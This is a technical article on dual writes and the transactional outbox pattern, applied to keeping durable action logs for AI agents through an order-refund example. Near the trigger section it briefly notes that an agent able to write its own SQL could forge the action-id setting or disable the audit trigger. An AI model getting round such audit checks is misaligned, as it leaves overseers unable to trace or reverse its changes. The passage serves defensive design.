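# Dual writes and the transactional outbox for AI agent actions

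## How a change and its record come apart

A dual write is a pair of writes to two separate systems that should succeed or fail together, although no transaction covers both. For example, a program might update its database and then publish a message, refresh a search index or append a line to an audit log. If the program crashes between the two writes, the systems disagree from then on, and neither has a record of the disagreement. The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, Kleppmann (2015) told a conference audience that dual writes are a bad idea.

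Two remedies are common. With a transactional outbox, a service stores the outgoing message in its own database together with the change, and a separate process delivers the message later. With the listen-to-yourself pattern, a service publishes the message first and updates its own database when it receives that message. Both came from ordinary business software. They matter for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that read and change data, because someone may later have to find, explain and undo what an agent did, and a badly timed crash can destroy the record they need.

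### Basic terms, and a refund of 80 euros

A transaction is a group of database operations that the database handles as a unit. The program opens the transaction, makes its changes and then commits, which makes them permanent. If the program fails before the commit, the database rolls the changes back. This property is called atomicity, and *Online Event Processing* (Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen, 2019) gives the usual definition, that after a failure either all of a transaction's writes take effect or none do. The guarantee normally doesn't extend to a second database, a mail server or a messaging system. Confluent's *Solving the Dual-Write Problem* bases its argument on this limit.

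An effect is a change that an action makes to stored data or to the outside world. An event is a stored or published statement that a particular change happened. Services usually exchange events through a broker, such as Apache Kafka, which is a server that receives messages and passes them to subscribers. The action log is the record from which people can reconstruct and reverse an agent's changes. It is durable, meaning that entries remain after the process that wrote them stops, and append-only, meaning that new entries never overwrite old ones.

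One example runs through everything that follows. A customer complains about order 1042, and a support agent decides to refund 80 euros. The model cannot do this alone, since a language model only writes text, as Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, points out. The agent runtime, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls (many authors call it a harness), passes the request to the shop's refund service. That service then does four things:

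- it changes the order's database row from `paid` to `refunded`;
- it publishes an `OrderRefunded` event to the broker;
- it calls a payment provider to return the money;
- it sends the customer an email.

No transaction spans any two of these systems. The payment call and the email have their own problems, mainly timeouts that leave it unclear whether they succeeded, so we'll consider only the row and the event for now. Suppose the shop's accounting system and the action log both subscribe to the broker. If an event never reaches the broker, the log won't have an entry for it.

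### Two possible orders, and where a crash can fall

The refund service can either commit the row first or publish first. A 2021 Red Hat comparison of transaction patterns calls these orders local-commit-then-publish and publish-then-local-commit. The table shows what happens in each order if the process dies at any given point.

| Order of the writes | Moment of the crash | Row for order 1042 | Event at the broker | Result |
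|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit, then publish | Before the commit | `paid` | none | Both agree: no refund |
| Commit, then publish | After the commit, before the broker has the event | `refunded` | none | **Change without event** |
| Commit, then publish | After the broker has the event | `refunded` | present | Both agree: refund |
| Publish, then commit | Before the broker has the event | `paid` | none | Both agree: no refund |
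| Publish, then commit | After the broker has the event, before the commit | `paid` | present | **Event without change** |
| Publish, then commit | After the commit | `refunded` | present | Both agree: refund |

Whichever write comes first, a failure between the two leaves a mismatch, and the order only determines which kind. If the row changes but no event follows, accounting never books the refund and the action log has no entry for it. Waldron's *The Dual Write Problem* describes the same failure at a bank, where the service deducts a bill from the customer's balance but never sends the event that should trigger the payment, so the bill stays unpaid. If the event goes out but the row doesn't change, accounting books an 80-euro refund that nobody made, and the action log lists a change that didn't happen.

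Either mismatch can occur without a crash. If the broker goes down right after the commit, the event goes unpublished, just as it would if the process had died. If the service publishes first, the database update may still fail because of a violated constraint or a dropped connection. Even when both writes succeed, Red Hat notes that a subscriber may receive the event before the commit, look up the order, and find it still `paid`. Publishing first also cannot work when the event must include an identifier that the database generates during the local transaction.

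Red Hat rates committing first as slightly better, and *Why the Outbox Pattern Solves the Dual-Write Problem*, a guide for .NET developers, calls publishing first strictly worse, because every subscriber then acts on data that was never saved. That judgement is sound for accounting or shipping, but less clear for an action log. A false entry names an order, so anyone who checks order 1042 against the database will find the error, whereas a missing entry gives nobody a reason to check. The agent designs in later sections accept the risk of recording a change that never happened, and add a way to settle such records.

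If the service commits the refund and then crashes, restarting it does not reveal whether the broker received the event, because the row reads `refunded` either way. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (Andreakis, 2026) states this problem as a theorem and proves it, with the proof checked in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof constructs two situations after a crash that look identical from the sending side and differ only in what the receiving side accepted. A recovery rule that reads only the sending side must do the same thing in both, so it either sends a duplicate in one or leaves work undone in the other. Better bookkeeping in the refund service cannot remove this limit, because the missing information is on the receiving side.

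### Fixes that leave the gap open

Most developers first try catching the error and publishing again. A retry helps when the network drops for a second and the process stays alive, since the event is still in memory. But if the operating system kills the process, the error handler never runs and the event is lost. Confluent points out that a reliable retry needs the event in durable storage, and storing it there is another write that can fail separately from the first. Scanning the database for unpublished refunds works better, but *Why the Outbox Pattern Solves the Dual-Write Problem* notes that a developer who builds that scan has begun to reinvent the outbox.

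Some error handlers set the row back to `paid` when publishing fails. This adds a third write, which can fail too. It also goes wrong when the broker accepted the event but the acknowledgement was lost, because the handler then undoes a refund whose event has already been published.

Another popular approach is to publish the event inside the open transaction. The service opens the transaction, updates the row, publishes the event and commits. The event still goes out before the commit, so if the service crashes between the two, the database rolls back the update but can't recall the message from Kafka. The same thing happens if the commit itself fails, for instance because the database detects a conflict with another transaction. If the service crashes before publishing, the update is rolled back and no event exists, so a quick test of that case can make the approach look correct. Even when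 nothing fails, the database keeps the row for order 1042 locked while the service waits for the broker's answer.

Many frameworks also offer an after-commit hook, a function that runs once the transaction has committed. A transaction that rolls back never triggers the hook, so no event goes out for a refund that the database rejected. However, the hook exists only in the memory of the running process. If the process dies after the commit but before the hook finishes, the row reads `refunded` and no event follows. According to a post on the blog of the stream-processing company Decodable, this commonly described technique is insufficient because processes shut down uncleanly, machines crash and networks stop working.

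In all these versions, once the service commits the change, any record that it still has to send the broker an event exists only in volatile memory. The outbox, described in the next section, fixes this by committing a record of the unsent event together with the change.

### How often it happens: an illustrative calculation

The gap lasts milliseconds, which makes it tempting to ignore. The figures here are invented to show the scale and come from no measurement. Let the refund service perform 10 writes a second, and let 5 milliseconds pass between the commit and the broker's receipt of the event. At a random moment, the average number of changes inside the gap is

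10 writes per second × 0.005 seconds = 0.05.

Now suppose that 40 times a day something kills the process abruptly. A deployment may fail to wait for running requests, the operating system may reclaim memory, or a machine may lose power. That gives

40 kills a day × 0.05 changes per kill = 2 mismatches a day.

The service performs 864,000 writes in the same day, so about one write in 430,000 goes wrong. The number of changes stranded by a kill depends on the write rate of the process that dies. If ten copies of the service share the 10 writes a second equally, killing one copy strands a tenth as many changes. The calculation also assumes that kills are unrelated to load, which is optimistic because processes tend to run out of memory when they are busy, and a busy broker responds slowly. If the gap grew to half a second during such an episode, a single kill would strand 5 changes on average.

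Outages do far more damage than kills. If the broker is unreachable for five minutes and the service has no durable retry, it loses

10 events per second × 300 seconds = 3,000 events.

An in-memory queue would resolve these 3,000 mismatches only if nobody restarted the service before the queue emptied, and people often restart services during an outage. A service that publishes first and stops on failure would avoid the mismatches, but it would refuse refunds for five minutes.

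Two mismatches a day will not show up on an error-rate chart, because a process killed between the two writes leaves no exception to count and every row in the database is valid on its own. Waldron says teams often defend the dual write by saying it has never caused them trouble, and replies that these inconsistencies raise no red flags and are very hard to trace back even when someone notices one. According to *Why the Outbox Pattern Solves the Dual-Write Problem*, teams usually discover a mismatch when a customer complains hours later.

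### When the caller is an agent

In conventional software, engineers can repair a missing event because the code path for refunds is fixed. They can list every order marked `refunded`, work out which events should exist, and publish the missing ones. An agent chooses its actions while it runs. It may refund one order, edit an address on the next and delete a duplicate account on a third, and the source code doesn't determine in advance which of these it will do. The action log connects the agent to order 1042. Without the entry, a person who asks what the agent changed on Tuesday gets an incomplete list, and a person who tries to reverse Tuesday's changes will miss this one. If an update overwrote an earlier value, the missing entry may have been the only record of that value.

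*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a paper on checking the lasting results of agent workflows, follows an invoice as an agent moves it from pending to paid. The paper observes that even when the agent produces a well-formed request, the connector dispatches it and the backend returns success, these signals together do not list what persisted. The changed row can outlast both the conversation and the process that caused it.

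A false entry creates a separate danger once people use the log to reverse actions. Suppose the log lists the refund of order 1042, but the row still reads `paid` and no money moved. An operator who "reverses" the refund by charging the customer 80 euros causes a loss where there was none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) includes the opposite case in its catalogue of agent failures, in which a runtime refunds a payment without having established whether the payment took place. The paper's model separates what happened from what the runtime observed, because an effect either occurred or did not, and "unknown" describes only the runtime's information.

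The agent reads records too, and acts on them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) stresses that an agent's beliefs can be wrong even when the agent and the tool both work correctly, because a reply went missing. Retrying is a sensible response to a planning mistake, but if a refund went through and only the reply was lost, retrying pays the customer twice.

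Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how much it matters when an agent's history misreports whether a write happened. They used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications backed by real databases, and froze an agent just after it had written to one of the databases. They then independently varied whether the agent's history showed a success or failure message for that write and whether the database contained it. From each of the four combinations, a model took over and tried to finish the task. The main experiment had 1,040 of these continuations, split between gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5.

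When the write had not happened, a false success message cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. This is the case of an event without a change, where the agent reads that order 1042 has been refunded and moves on. When the write had happened, a false failure message cut completion from 49% to 38%. In tasks where the write had inserted a new database row, claude-sonnet-5 inserted a duplicate row in 51% of runs after the false failure message, compared with 4% after the true success message. For gpt-5.5, the researchers could not establish that the message affected how often the model repeated the request.

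These effects are large, but the wording of the failure message may account for part of the duplication. The message explicitly stated that no application data had changed, whereas a runtime that has lost a reply would more likely return a bare error. Pakhomov and colleagues also created the disagreements themselves on AppWorld, so their figures measure the effects of a false record but not how often one arises.

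*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines failures in recorded AppWorld runs that were not deliberately injected. The agents wrote blocks of code containing several writes, and sometimes a block failed after the first few writes had taken effect. The agent received only an error message. The researchers sampled 200 such cases, confirmed from the database that 145 were half-completed, and could judge the aftermath in 143. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the full collection, the rate is about one in four, with an interval from 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect, and the rest deleted user data or made some other wrong change. Nearly all the confirmed cases involve a shopping application, and only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026, so the rate is weak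 evidence about current agents in other settings.

An ordinary exception was enough to cause all this, with no process crash, because the agent rewrote the block and ran it again without checking what the failed attempt had done. A complete action log would let the runtime check for an earlier refund of order 1042 before allowing a second one, though it would not force the agent to check.

### Two properties to hold a design to

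The two kinds of mismatch lead to two requirements, and the rest of the design work is measured against them:

1. No effect occurs without an earlier or simultaneous durable record.
2. Every record eventually gets a known outcome.

The first property rules out a change without an event. The record can be "simultaneous" with the change when both are in the same database and one transaction can commit them, as with the row for order 1042. The payment provider's ledger is in a different system, so the record of a refund has to come first and can only state that the agent intends to refund 80 euros. "Durable" rules out keeping the record in memory until after the effect, as the after-commit hook does.

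The second property covers a case that the first one allows. If the service writes its record and then crashes, the record may describe a refund that never happened, and a person or process must later check whether it did. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the property is hard to test, because an open record could still be settled later. A builder must therefore choose a limit, say fifteen minutes, after which an open record raises an alarm.

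Joshi takes a more practical approach and reaches similar requirements in a catalogue of decisions that every agent runtime has to make. One entry requires the runtime to log a call with side effects before running it. Another requires every call the model issues to end up with exactly one result, matched to the call by its identifier. Both requirements held in scripted tests of Crewroom, a desktop runtime that Joshi built, but this shows only that they are workable in that one program.

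A design can satisfy one property and fail the other. A service that logs each refund only after the payment provider confirms it knows the outcome of every entry, but has no record of a refund if it crashes before logging it. A service that logs each refund it intends to make but never follows up can't tell which ones went through. Even a design with both properties can allow a double refund. If the agent mistakenly pays a customer 80 euros twice, recording each payment beforehand and confirming its outcome afterward, the shop loses 80 euros even though the log is complete and correct.

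## Writing the change and its event in one transaction

With an outbox, the refund service no longer contacts the broker. It writes the `OrderRefunded` event into a table beside the orders, in the same transaction as the change to the order, and a separate process, the relay, later reads that table and passes the event on. For order 1042 the write looks like this in PostgreSQL:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
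   SET status = 'refunded'
 WHERE id = 1042 AND status = 'paid';

INSERT INTO outbox (id, aggregatetype, aggregateid, type, payload)
VALUES (gen_random_uuid(), 'order', '1042', 'OrderRefunded',
        '{"orderId": 1042, "amountCents": 8000, "currency": "EUR"}');

COMMIT;
```

Until the `COMMIT`, other users of the database still see `paid` and no event. Both rows then become visible together.

The transaction guarantees that the `UPDATE` and the `INSERT` take effect together, but not that the `UPDATE` changes a row. In SQL, an update that matches no row is not an error. If another request refunded the order a moment earlier, the `UPDATE` changes nothing, the `INSERT` still succeeds, and the commit stores an event without a change. The service therefore has to check that the `UPDATE` changed exactly one row, and roll back if it didn't.

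### What a crash can leave behind

A database uses its transaction log, a file to which it appends every change, to make a commit atomic. PostgreSQL calls this file the write-ahead log (WAL), and MySQL has a comparable one called the binlog. The database writes the new order status and the outbox row to the log, followed by a single commit record. After a crash, it treats any transaction without a commit record as if it had never run. Since one commit record covers both rows, the database keeps either both or neither.

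| Moment of the crash | Row for order 1042 after restart | Outbox row after restart | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the `UPDATE` and the `INSERT` | `paid` | none | Nothing: no refund, no event |
| After the `INSERT`, before the commit | `paid` | none | Nothing: no refund, no event |
| After the commit, before the relay has read the outbox | `refunded` | present | The relay publishes the event |
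| After the broker has the event, before the relay has noted the delivery | `refunded` | present | The relay publishes the event again |

A crash right after the commit no longer loses the event, which stays in the outbox until the relay is running again. arc42, a site on software architecture, describes the same crash for an order that has just been paid. Invoicing and shipping still receive the payment event, but late. Until they do, the systems are inconsistent, because the order has already changed.

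The service can also crash or lose its connection while waiting for the reply to `COMMIT`, which leaves it unclear whether the refund was committed. If the service generated the outbox row's `id` itself and kept it, it can reconnect and look for the row to find out. This works because all the information it needs is now in one database.

*Consistent Database and Message Queue Writes*, a programmer's article on the pattern, says that the outbox prevents both one-sided failures, but that a message can still be published more than once. The relay also writes to two systems, so the limit that Andreakis proved still applies between the relay and the broker. After a crash, the relay resends any event whose delivery it hasn't recorded. Subscribers have to recognise the duplicate, and the next section explains how.

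All of this assumes that a commit is durable. With `synchronous_commit = off`, PostgreSQL can report a commit before the log has reached the disk. A relay can then read the outbox row and publish it just before a power failure erases both the row and the refund, leaving an event without a change. Switching to a standby server that hasn't yet received the latest transactions can do the same. The application code looks correct either way, so anyone judging such a system should ask about both the commit setting and how transactions are replicated to the standby.

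### Where the idea comes from

Programmers kept message queues in databases long before Kafka existed. Bernstein, Hsu and Mann (1990) studied how to pass requests reliably between clients and servers using transactions and queues that survive a crash, in *Implementing Recoverable Requests Using Queues*. In *Queues Are Databases*, Gray (1995) traced queued processing back further, to IBM's transaction system IMS, and counted thirty years of experience with it.

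Gray split a queued request into three transactions. The client puts a request in a queue; the server takes it out, does the work and queues a response; and the client collects the response. The server's transaction already contains the outbox write, because the work and the outgoing message commit together. Gray also wanted the queue inside the database because a queue needs locking, recovery, backup, security and monitoring, which a database already has. He conceded that his argument presumed a database present on every machine, which was untrue of the varied computers of the time. In 2004, Gray's *The Revolution In Database System Architecture* reported that all the major database systems included a queuing system.

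Helland (2007), in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions*, reached the same approach by considering applications whose data outgrows any single machine. He proposed that a transaction should cover only one entity, a collection of data with its own key that always stays together on one machine. Entities then have to communicate by messages. If a program sends a message during a transaction that later aborts, it has "no memory of causing something to happen", even though the thing does happen. Helland therefore treated queuing the message as part of the transaction. His description closely fits an agent's action log, which is the record people consult afterwards.

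A year later, Pritchett's *Base* gave a worked example from his time at eBay. Each sale adds a row to a transaction table and should also raise the buyer's and seller's running totals, which may be on another machine. Pritchett's program inserts the sale and queues a message about the totals in one transaction, and a separate component applies the message later. He called keeping the queue's storage on the same resource as the database the most critical factor, because only then can one ordinary commit cover both.

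The vocabulary most developers use today appears in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, an entry in Chris Richardson's online catalogue of designs for microservices, which are small services that each own their data. The entry names the participants as a sender, a database, a message outbox and a message relay. It also requires messages to reach the broker in the sequence the service sent them, even when several copies of the service update the same order. The refund example has not needed this requirement so far.

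### The columns of the outbox table

Debezium is an open-source program that reads committed changes from a database's transaction log, a technique called change data capture, and it can serve as the relay. Its default table is a sensible starting point even for a team that uses a different relay. It has five columns, and Red Hat's *Applying transformations to modify messages exchanged with Apache Kafka* documents the effect of each:

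- `id` is a unique identifier for the event. Debezium puts it in a message header, where subscribers can use it to discard duplicates.
- `aggregatetype` names the kind of thing that changed. An aggregate is a group of data that changes as a unit, such as an order with its line items. By default Debezium appends this value to the name of the topic, the named stream at the broker to which it sends the event, so an event about an `order` goes to `outbox.event.order`.
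- `aggregateid` identifies the particular thing, here order 1042. Debezium uses it as the message key. Kafka divides a topic into partitions and keeps messages in order only within a partition, so events about one order need the same key.
- `type` states what happened, here `OrderRefunded`.
- `payload` contains the body of the event, usually as JSON.

The payload should contain the complete event, not a reference to the order. *The Transactional Outbox Pattern*, a tutorial in Go and PostgreSQL, makes this a rule so that the relay never has to reconstruct an event from the business tables. If the payload contained only "order 1042" and a colleague reopened the order before the relay ran, the relay would look up the order and publish its newer state as a refund event. Red Hat warns of the same problem in Debezium's ordinary capture of MongoDB documents. The connector queries the collection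 to get a document's state after an update, and the result may already include later changes.

Subscribers may read an event long after the service that wrote it has changed. In Decodable's post, software engineer Gunnar Morling therefore treats the payload as a contract independent of the service's own tables. The service may add fields and drop optional ones, and subscribers built for the old format can still read the new one.

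The choice of relay also affects the design of the outbox table. The table in *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* has four more columns, where a polling relay records when it published a row, how many times it has tried, when it should try again and how long it may hold the row. Debezium stores its progress outside the table and is designed for a table to which programs only add rows. According to Debezium's *Outbox Event Router*, updating an outbox row triggers a warning by default, and a stricter setting stops the connector. A team that switches from a polling relay to Debezium should therefore drop those four columns.

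### What an agent's entry needs

The `OrderRefunded` event is enough for accounting, but it doesn't identify the agent that made the refund, the request behind it or the earlier state of the order. Someone who has to reverse the change needs all of these. Debezium doesn't prescribe any fields for this purpose, but it accepts extra columns and can copy them into message headers or into an envelope around the payload. Headers are less disruptive because an envelope changes the message format for every existing subscriber.

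A second outbox row in the same transaction keeps the two purposes apart:

```sql
INSERT INTO outbox (id, aggregatetype, aggregateid, type, payload)
VALUES (gen_random_uuid(), 'agent-action', '1042', 'AgentChangedOrder',
        '{"actionId": "act-5521", "runId": "run-310", "step": 4,
          "tool": "refund_order",
          "arguments": {"orderId": 1042, "amountCents": 8000},
          "before": {"status": "paid"},
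          "after":  {"status": "refunded"},
          "authority": {"agent": "support-agent",
                        "request": "ticket-907",
                        "rule": "refunds up to 100 euros, version 12"}}');
```

This row's `aggregatetype` routes it to its own topic, `outbox.event.agent-action`. The action log subscribes to that topic but accounting doesn't, so the details of the customer's complaint stay out of the accounts.

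The action identifier belongs to one tool call. If the call changes several rows, each entry has the same `actionId`, so a person can find and reverse the changes together. The run identifier does the same for everything the agent did in one piece of work. The step number matters because a reversal normally has to undo the latest change first, and messages may arrive out of order.

The tool and `arguments` fields record what the model requested, which may differ from what the service did. If the model requested a refund of 80 euros and the service refunded 60 because the order had already been partly refunded, comparing `arguments` with the recorded change helps locate the mistake.

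The value before the change takes the most care to record. For the refund, that value is certain because the `UPDATE` only matches an order that is still `paid`. An address edit has no such condition, so if the service reads the old address before opening the transaction, somebody may change it in between. The service should read the old value inside the transaction with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which locks the row until the commit. For a deletion, the entry needs the complete row and any dependent rows that the database deletes automatically. Some stores also need preparation. Red Hat notes that Debezium can supply a MongoDB document's earlier state only from MongoDB 6.0 onwards, and only if the team has selected a capture mode that includes it.

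A reversal also uses the value after the change. Before restoring the old address, the person or program should check that the current address is still the one the agent wrote. If it isn't, somebody has edited it since, and restoring the old value would overwrite that edit. For the refund, restoring `paid` corrects only the order row. The 80 euros are with the payment provider, and getting them back requires a new charge.

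The authority field records which agent acted, at whose request, and under which rule or approval. If the rule is a refund policy, the entry names the version, because the shop may have changed the policy by the time anyone reads the entry. The service should take the agent's identity from the credentials the runtime used to call it, never from arguments the model wrote, because a model that has misread its instructions or been manipulated by a customer's message can write any name into a tool call.

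### Where to put the outbox

An ordinary table is the simplest choice and works with any relay. Anyone with a database client can see which events are waiting. The table grows until something deletes the delivered rows, and this chore is much of the reason people dislike the pattern.

With change data capture, the service can insert the outbox row and immediately delete it in the same transaction. The relay still reads the insertion from the transaction log, and Debezium ignores the deletion. Morling points out that a query on the table always finds it empty. No cleanup job is needed, although PostgreSQL still has to reclaim the space of each deleted row. This doesn't work with a polling relay, which queries the table and would never find an event to send.

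PostgreSQL offers a way to do without the table. The function `pg_logical_emit_message` writes a message directly into the transaction log:

```sql
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(
  true,                       -- part of this transaction
  'orders',                   -- a prefix that relays can filter on
  '{"type": "OrderRefunded", "orderId": 1042, "amountCents": 8000}');
```

The first argument must be `true` so that the message takes effect only if the transaction commits. If it is `false`, PostgreSQL writes the message immediately and a rollback does not remove it, which leaves an event without a change. Morling recommends this log-only outbox to anyone using PostgreSQL because there is no table to clean and the database discards old log segments automatically.

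MySQL's BLACKHOLE storage engine can give a similar result. It discards every row written to its tables, but the writes still appear in the binlog, where a relay can read them. According to Morling, one transaction can cover both a BLACKHOLE table and the ordinary tables that hold the orders.

Log-only outboxes are tidy, but they can lose an agent's entries, a risk that Morling's recommendation doesn't address. PostgreSQL uses a replication slot to track how far a relay has read and to keep the log it still needs. If an administrator drops the slot while the relay is behind, or PostgreSQL invalidates it to save disk space, the unread messages are lost, and there is no table from which to resend them. Accounting could rebuild its missing events from the orders, but the agent's reasons and the earlier values would be gone. It is safer to write these entries to an ordinary table and keep them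 there until the action log has its own copy.

Some databases cannot cover two records with one transaction. For these, Richardson makes the outbox a property of each record. The order then contains its own unsent events:

```json
{
  "_id": 1042,
  "status": "refunded",
  "outbox": [
    {"id": "evt-8812", "type": "OrderRefunded", "amountCents": 8000}
  ]
}
```

A single write to one document sets the status and appends the event, and the database applies such a write completely or not at all. This is Helland's entity in practice, and *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions: An Apostate's Implementation*, a programmer's series based on his paper, also saves the messages inside the entity. The relay has to find documents with unsent events and remove each event after delivery. On Amazon's DynamoDB, it can read the table's change stream, which Richardson's *Pattern: Transaction log tailing*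 lists alongside the PostgreSQL and MySQL logs.

A tool call that changes two documents can fail halfway. Suppose the refund must also lower the customer's loyalty points, which are stored in a separate document. Each write includes its own entry, so every change is recorded. But a crash between the writes leaves the order refunded and the points unchanged, and somebody must finish or reverse the action, using the shared `actionId` to see how far it got. MongoDB offers transactions across several documents. The layout in Debezium's *MongoDB Outbox Event Router*, which has a separate outbox collection whose fields match the five columns above, is safe only if the service uses such a transaction.

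### Why an emptied outbox is not an action log

Most guides advise deleting outbox messages once the relay has delivered them, since they are no longer needed. *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* keeps delivered rows for seven days, then deletes them in batches of ten thousand because one huge deletion would hold locks for a long time. The seven days help with debugging: if a subscriber claims that it never received an event, the row is still there as evidence that it was delivered. An action log must still hold its records when questions come up months later, so a week is far too short.

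The broker is a poor place to keep the permanent copy. Kafka deletes messages after seven days by default, and its compaction feature, which can keep data indefinitely, retains only the newest message for each key. If a whole topic is lost, Morling suggests going through the existing data and writing a new event for each record with its current state. That is enough to repair a warehouse's stock list, which needs only the current state. For the action log, it would produce an entry showing that order 1042 is refunded, but without the agent, request or earlier value, because the orders table never contained them.

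The lasting copy can sensibly go in the same database as the order or in a separate store. In the same database, the service adds the agent's entry to an `action_log` table in the same transaction as the change, so the log is complete at every commit and needs no relay. However, a disk failure, a careless administrator or an agent with broad database rights can damage the order and its log entry together. In a separate store with separate credentials, the relay can add entries, but neither the agent nor the refund service can alter them. Entries arrive there a little late and sometimes twice, so the store should reject any `id` it already has.

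The separate store is worth the effort for an agent that can change important data. The outbox row serves as the record until the copy exists, so the cleaning job may delete an agent's row only after finding its `id` in the action log. Deleting the row when the broker acknowledges the message is too early, because the program that writes the log may still fail to store the entry, and the broker's own copy expires.

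A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the volume. If an entry takes 1 kilobyte and the service writes 10 a second, as in the earlier example, then

864,000 entries a day × 1 kilobyte ≈ 0.86 gigabytes a day.

Seven days of events in an outbox take up about 6 gigabytes, which is little for a production database. A log that keeps a year of events takes up about 315 gigabytes, which is a good reason to put it in cheaper storage.

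How long to keep the log depends on how long someone may need to explain or reverse a change. If customers can dispute a refund for 180 days, the shop must keep the entries for those 180 days plus the time needed to investigate. People usually need to explain a change for longer than they need to reverse it, since later edits leave no reason to restore an old address. Old values also tend to contain personal data that the shop should not keep indefinitely. A builder can store them in a separate table under the same `actionId` and delete them earlier, so that the log still shows who changed what without the customer's former address.

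### The load on the database and the extra machinery

Developers have objected to outboxes for about as long as they have used them, and two early complaints are still common. In a 2011 comment on Pritchett's article, Karl Banke complained that putting a queue in every data store soon requires a lot of plumbing code or infrastructure, and that the housekeeping slows the databases down.

Gray warned that queues place extreme demands on a database because every message requires an insert followed by a commit. The outbox avoids much of this overhead because the refund needs a commit anyway, and the event shares it. Morling similarly argues that each transaction has a baseline overhead and that one more insert will rarely be significant. He adds that a log-only outbox removes most of the storage burden, and that he has met the objection about load mainly as a theoretical concern.

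His argument is plausible, but it rests on experience and he gives no measurements. He says a team can settle the matter only with its own workload. The agent's entry is also larger than the small event he has in mind, because a tool call that deletes a large document adds the whole document to the transaction. An ordinary table needs continual cleaning at high volume, so *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* advises checking that PostgreSQL's automatic clean-up keeps up. None of this should matter for a support agent that makes a few changes a minute, but a service with thousands of writes a second ought to test before it commits to a design.

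Morling concedes that the relay is one more component to run, update and secure. But he argues that many organisations need change data capture for other purposes anyway, and that Java applications can run Debezium inside the service as a library. He also thinks the pattern can simplify application code, since developers work only with the database and don't have to deal with Kafka's settings. In Quarkus, a Java framework, a developer only has to fire an event inside a transactional method, and an extension writes the outbox row.

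The reply about change data capture is weak for a small shop that doesn't use it, but such a shop may not need the full outbox pattern. If its action log is a table in the same database and no other system needs to be notified of the refund, one transaction can record both the refund and the log entry, with nothing to relay. The shop needs the outbox and relay once the log moves to a separate store or accounting has to be notified.

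Another drawback Richardson lists is that a developer may forget to write the event. The transaction is still valid and the order changes, but no event records the change. Agents make this more likely because teams keep adding tools, and each new tool is another chance to forget. A framework extension helps only the code that uses it.

A database trigger, a function that the database runs whenever a row changes, gives stronger protection. It runs inside the same transaction, sees the old and new values of the row, and can write the agent's entry without any help from the tool's author. It doesn't know which action caused the change, but the runtime can supply that through a setting that lasts for one transaction:

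```sql
SET LOCAL app.action_id = 'act-5521';
```

If the setting is missing, the trigger can fail closed by raising an error, which makes the database reject the change. This check doesn't protect against a model that writes its own SQL, because the model can set `app.action_id` to any value, or disable the trigger if its account has permission. An agent with that kind of access should instead work through database functions that it can call but not edit.

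## Delivering events from the outbox

When the refund of order 1042 commits, its event is in the outbox, but neither accounting nor the action log has received it. The relay still has to find the row, pass it to the broker and keep track of what it has sent. It can either query the outbox table at short intervals (polling) or read the database's transaction log.

### Polling the outbox table

A polling relay needs a column that sorts, because the random `id` doesn't show which row is older. In what follows, `seq` is a number that PostgreSQL assigns when the service inserts the row. The relay in *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* wakes every half second and works through these steps:

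1. It claims up to 100 unsent rows by writing a lease into each, a time until which no other copy of the relay may take the row.
2. It commits the claim, which releases the database's locks on those rows.
3. It publishes the rows one at a time.
4. After each success it fills in the row's `published_at`.
5. After a failure it sets a later time for the next attempt, and the wait doubles with every attempt.

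Fitted to the refund service's table, the claim looks like this:

```sql
WITH due AS (
  SELECT seq FROM outbox
   WHERE attempts < 10
     AND published_at IS NULL
     AND coalesce(leased_until, '-infinity') < now()
     AND next_attempt_at <= now()
   ORDER BY seq LIMIT 100
   FOR UPDATE SKIP LOCKED
), claimed AS (
  UPDATE outbox o
     SET attempts = o.attempts + 1,
         leased_until = now() + interval '30 seconds'
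    FROM due WHERE o.seq = due.seq
  RETURNING o.*
)
SELECT * FROM claimed ORDER BY seq;
```

`SKIP LOCKED` makes the query skip rows that another copy of the relay has locked, so several copies can share the table without waiting for each other. If the relay held its locks while publishing, a slow broker would delay everything else that needs those rows. The relay therefore holds a lease instead of a lock while it publishes. If the relay dies, the lease expires and another copy claims the rows. With a batch of 100 rows and a lease of 30 seconds, the relay has an average of 300 milliseconds to publish each message. If the broker takes longer than that, the lease expires before the first copy finishes the batch, and a second copy starts publishing the remaining rows as well.

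PostgreSQL's `NOTIFY` command can shorten the wait. The service calls it inside the refund's transaction, and PostgreSQL wakes the relay only if that transaction commits. A notification sent while the relay is reconnecting is lost, so the relay still has to poll.

### Reading the transaction log

A relay can read outbox rows from the transaction log, which already contains all of them. With PostgreSQL, Debezium does this through a replication slot, which records how far one reader has got. Once a transaction commits, PostgreSQL sends its changes to Debezium, which turns each new outbox row into a message and sends it to Kafka. Debezium's position is a log sequence number (LSN), a byte offset in the log. Kafka Connect, the framework in which Debezium usually runs, stores this position in a Kafka topic. Debezium also confirms the position to PostgreSQL, which can then delete older log files.

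These positions advance separately. ShiftMag's *How to Survive Database Failover* concludes that the arrangement works only if PostgreSQL still has every log record that Debezium might request from its last stored position. Debezium repeats events if it resumes too early and skips some if it resumes too late.

| | Polling | Reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Usual delay | Up to one interval, here half a second | Tens of milliseconds |
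| Work for the database | Regular queries, and two updates per event | Decoding the log |
| Order of events | Order of `seq`, with the exceptions below | Order of commits |
| Where it works | Any SQL database | Databases whose log a tool can read |
| When the relay stops | Unsent rows pile up in one table | The server keeps all its log files |

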